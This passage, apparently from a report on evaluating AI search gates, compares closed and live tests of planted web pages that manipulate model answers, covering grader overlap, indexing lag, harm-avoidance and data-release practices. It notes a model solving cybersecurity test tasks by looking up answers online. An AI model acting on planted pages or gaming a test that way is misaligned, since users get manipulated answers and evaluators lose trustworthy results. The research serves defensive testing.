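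The choice of models may explain part of the larger gap, because the most easily fooled models produced most of the 189 manipulated answers and may also rate answers generously. The ratings measured how credible an answer looked, not whether it was true.

The outside grader wasn't fully independent either. GPT-5.4-mini was one of the 13 tested models, and it also wrote the first drafts of the planted pages and judged whether each attack had succeeded. This overlap hardly affects the 0.312 figure, because only two of the manipulated answers came from GPT-5.4-mini. Claude Opus 4.7 re-judged a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's cases and reached the same verdict on all of them, but Chen and colleagues did not repeat the whole evaluation with a different judge. They also corrected one label by hand, after the judge wrongly reported a successful attack in a clean run.

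If the operator knows which add-ons are harmful, ordinary code can score a gate's main result by comparing each verdict with the right answer, so no model is needed as judge. Gupta and colleagues scored tool use with fixed rules of this kind, though the rules raised false alarms on 1.4 to 3.4 per cent of harmless runs.

### Closed tests and the live web

In a closed test, the researchers control which pages the model reads. This let Chen and colleagues give 13 models the same planted pages without publishing anything on the web. The test was less realistic than a live search, however, because the stored results could not reproduce changes in ranking, the arrival of new pages, or competition from other sites. Chen and colleagues also suspect that attacks would have succeeded slightly more often if every stored result had included the full page.

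A live experiment includes the search engine's behaviour. Guerra and colleagues learned that a planted page's success depended heavily on where they published it, which a test that inserts pages directly can't measure. But they couldn't keep the web from changing or see everything the search products did, and account limits slowed them to batches of 40 questions an hour. The study cost $1,080 for 56 topics.

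A model with internet access may also find the answers to its test. NIST, the US standards agency, found that GPT-5 solved three of the tasks in a cybersecurity test by looking up solutions online. A gate could likewise find the answer if its search returned a researcher's page explaining that the invoice reader was invented for an experiment.

A closed test starts with a planted page already in the search results, so only a live test can show how often the search returns one. Measuring indexing lag also takes a live test, in which the operator publishes a harmless page, corrects it, and times how long the gate takes to find each version. An operator could run a large closed test after every change to the gate and a small live test occasionally.

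### Testing without causing harm

Live testing puts false pages where strangers can find them, so Guerra and colleagues used harmless claims and fictional people. They discarded an invented medical regimen in case somebody followed it, did not promote the pages, and took them down afterwards. They also reported to OpenAI that ChatGPT's interface revealed detailed search queries, which an attacker could use.

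Researchers disagree about how much to release. Guerra and colleagues published their code and their collection of pages, and acknowledged that the work could help attackers. Chen and colleagues published their code, questions and overall results, but share the planted documents only with people who agree not to use them on the live web. Nawal and colleagues restrict HarmURLBench's addresses and stored pages to identified researchers who accept its terms, and let website owners request removal.

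False refusals are harder to test live than false approvals. Testing them on a real product would mean publishing false accusations against its maker, and the indexing experiments suggest that the accusations could keep circulating after the operator deleted them. An operator can avoid this by using an invented add-on or by keeping the accusations inside a closed test.
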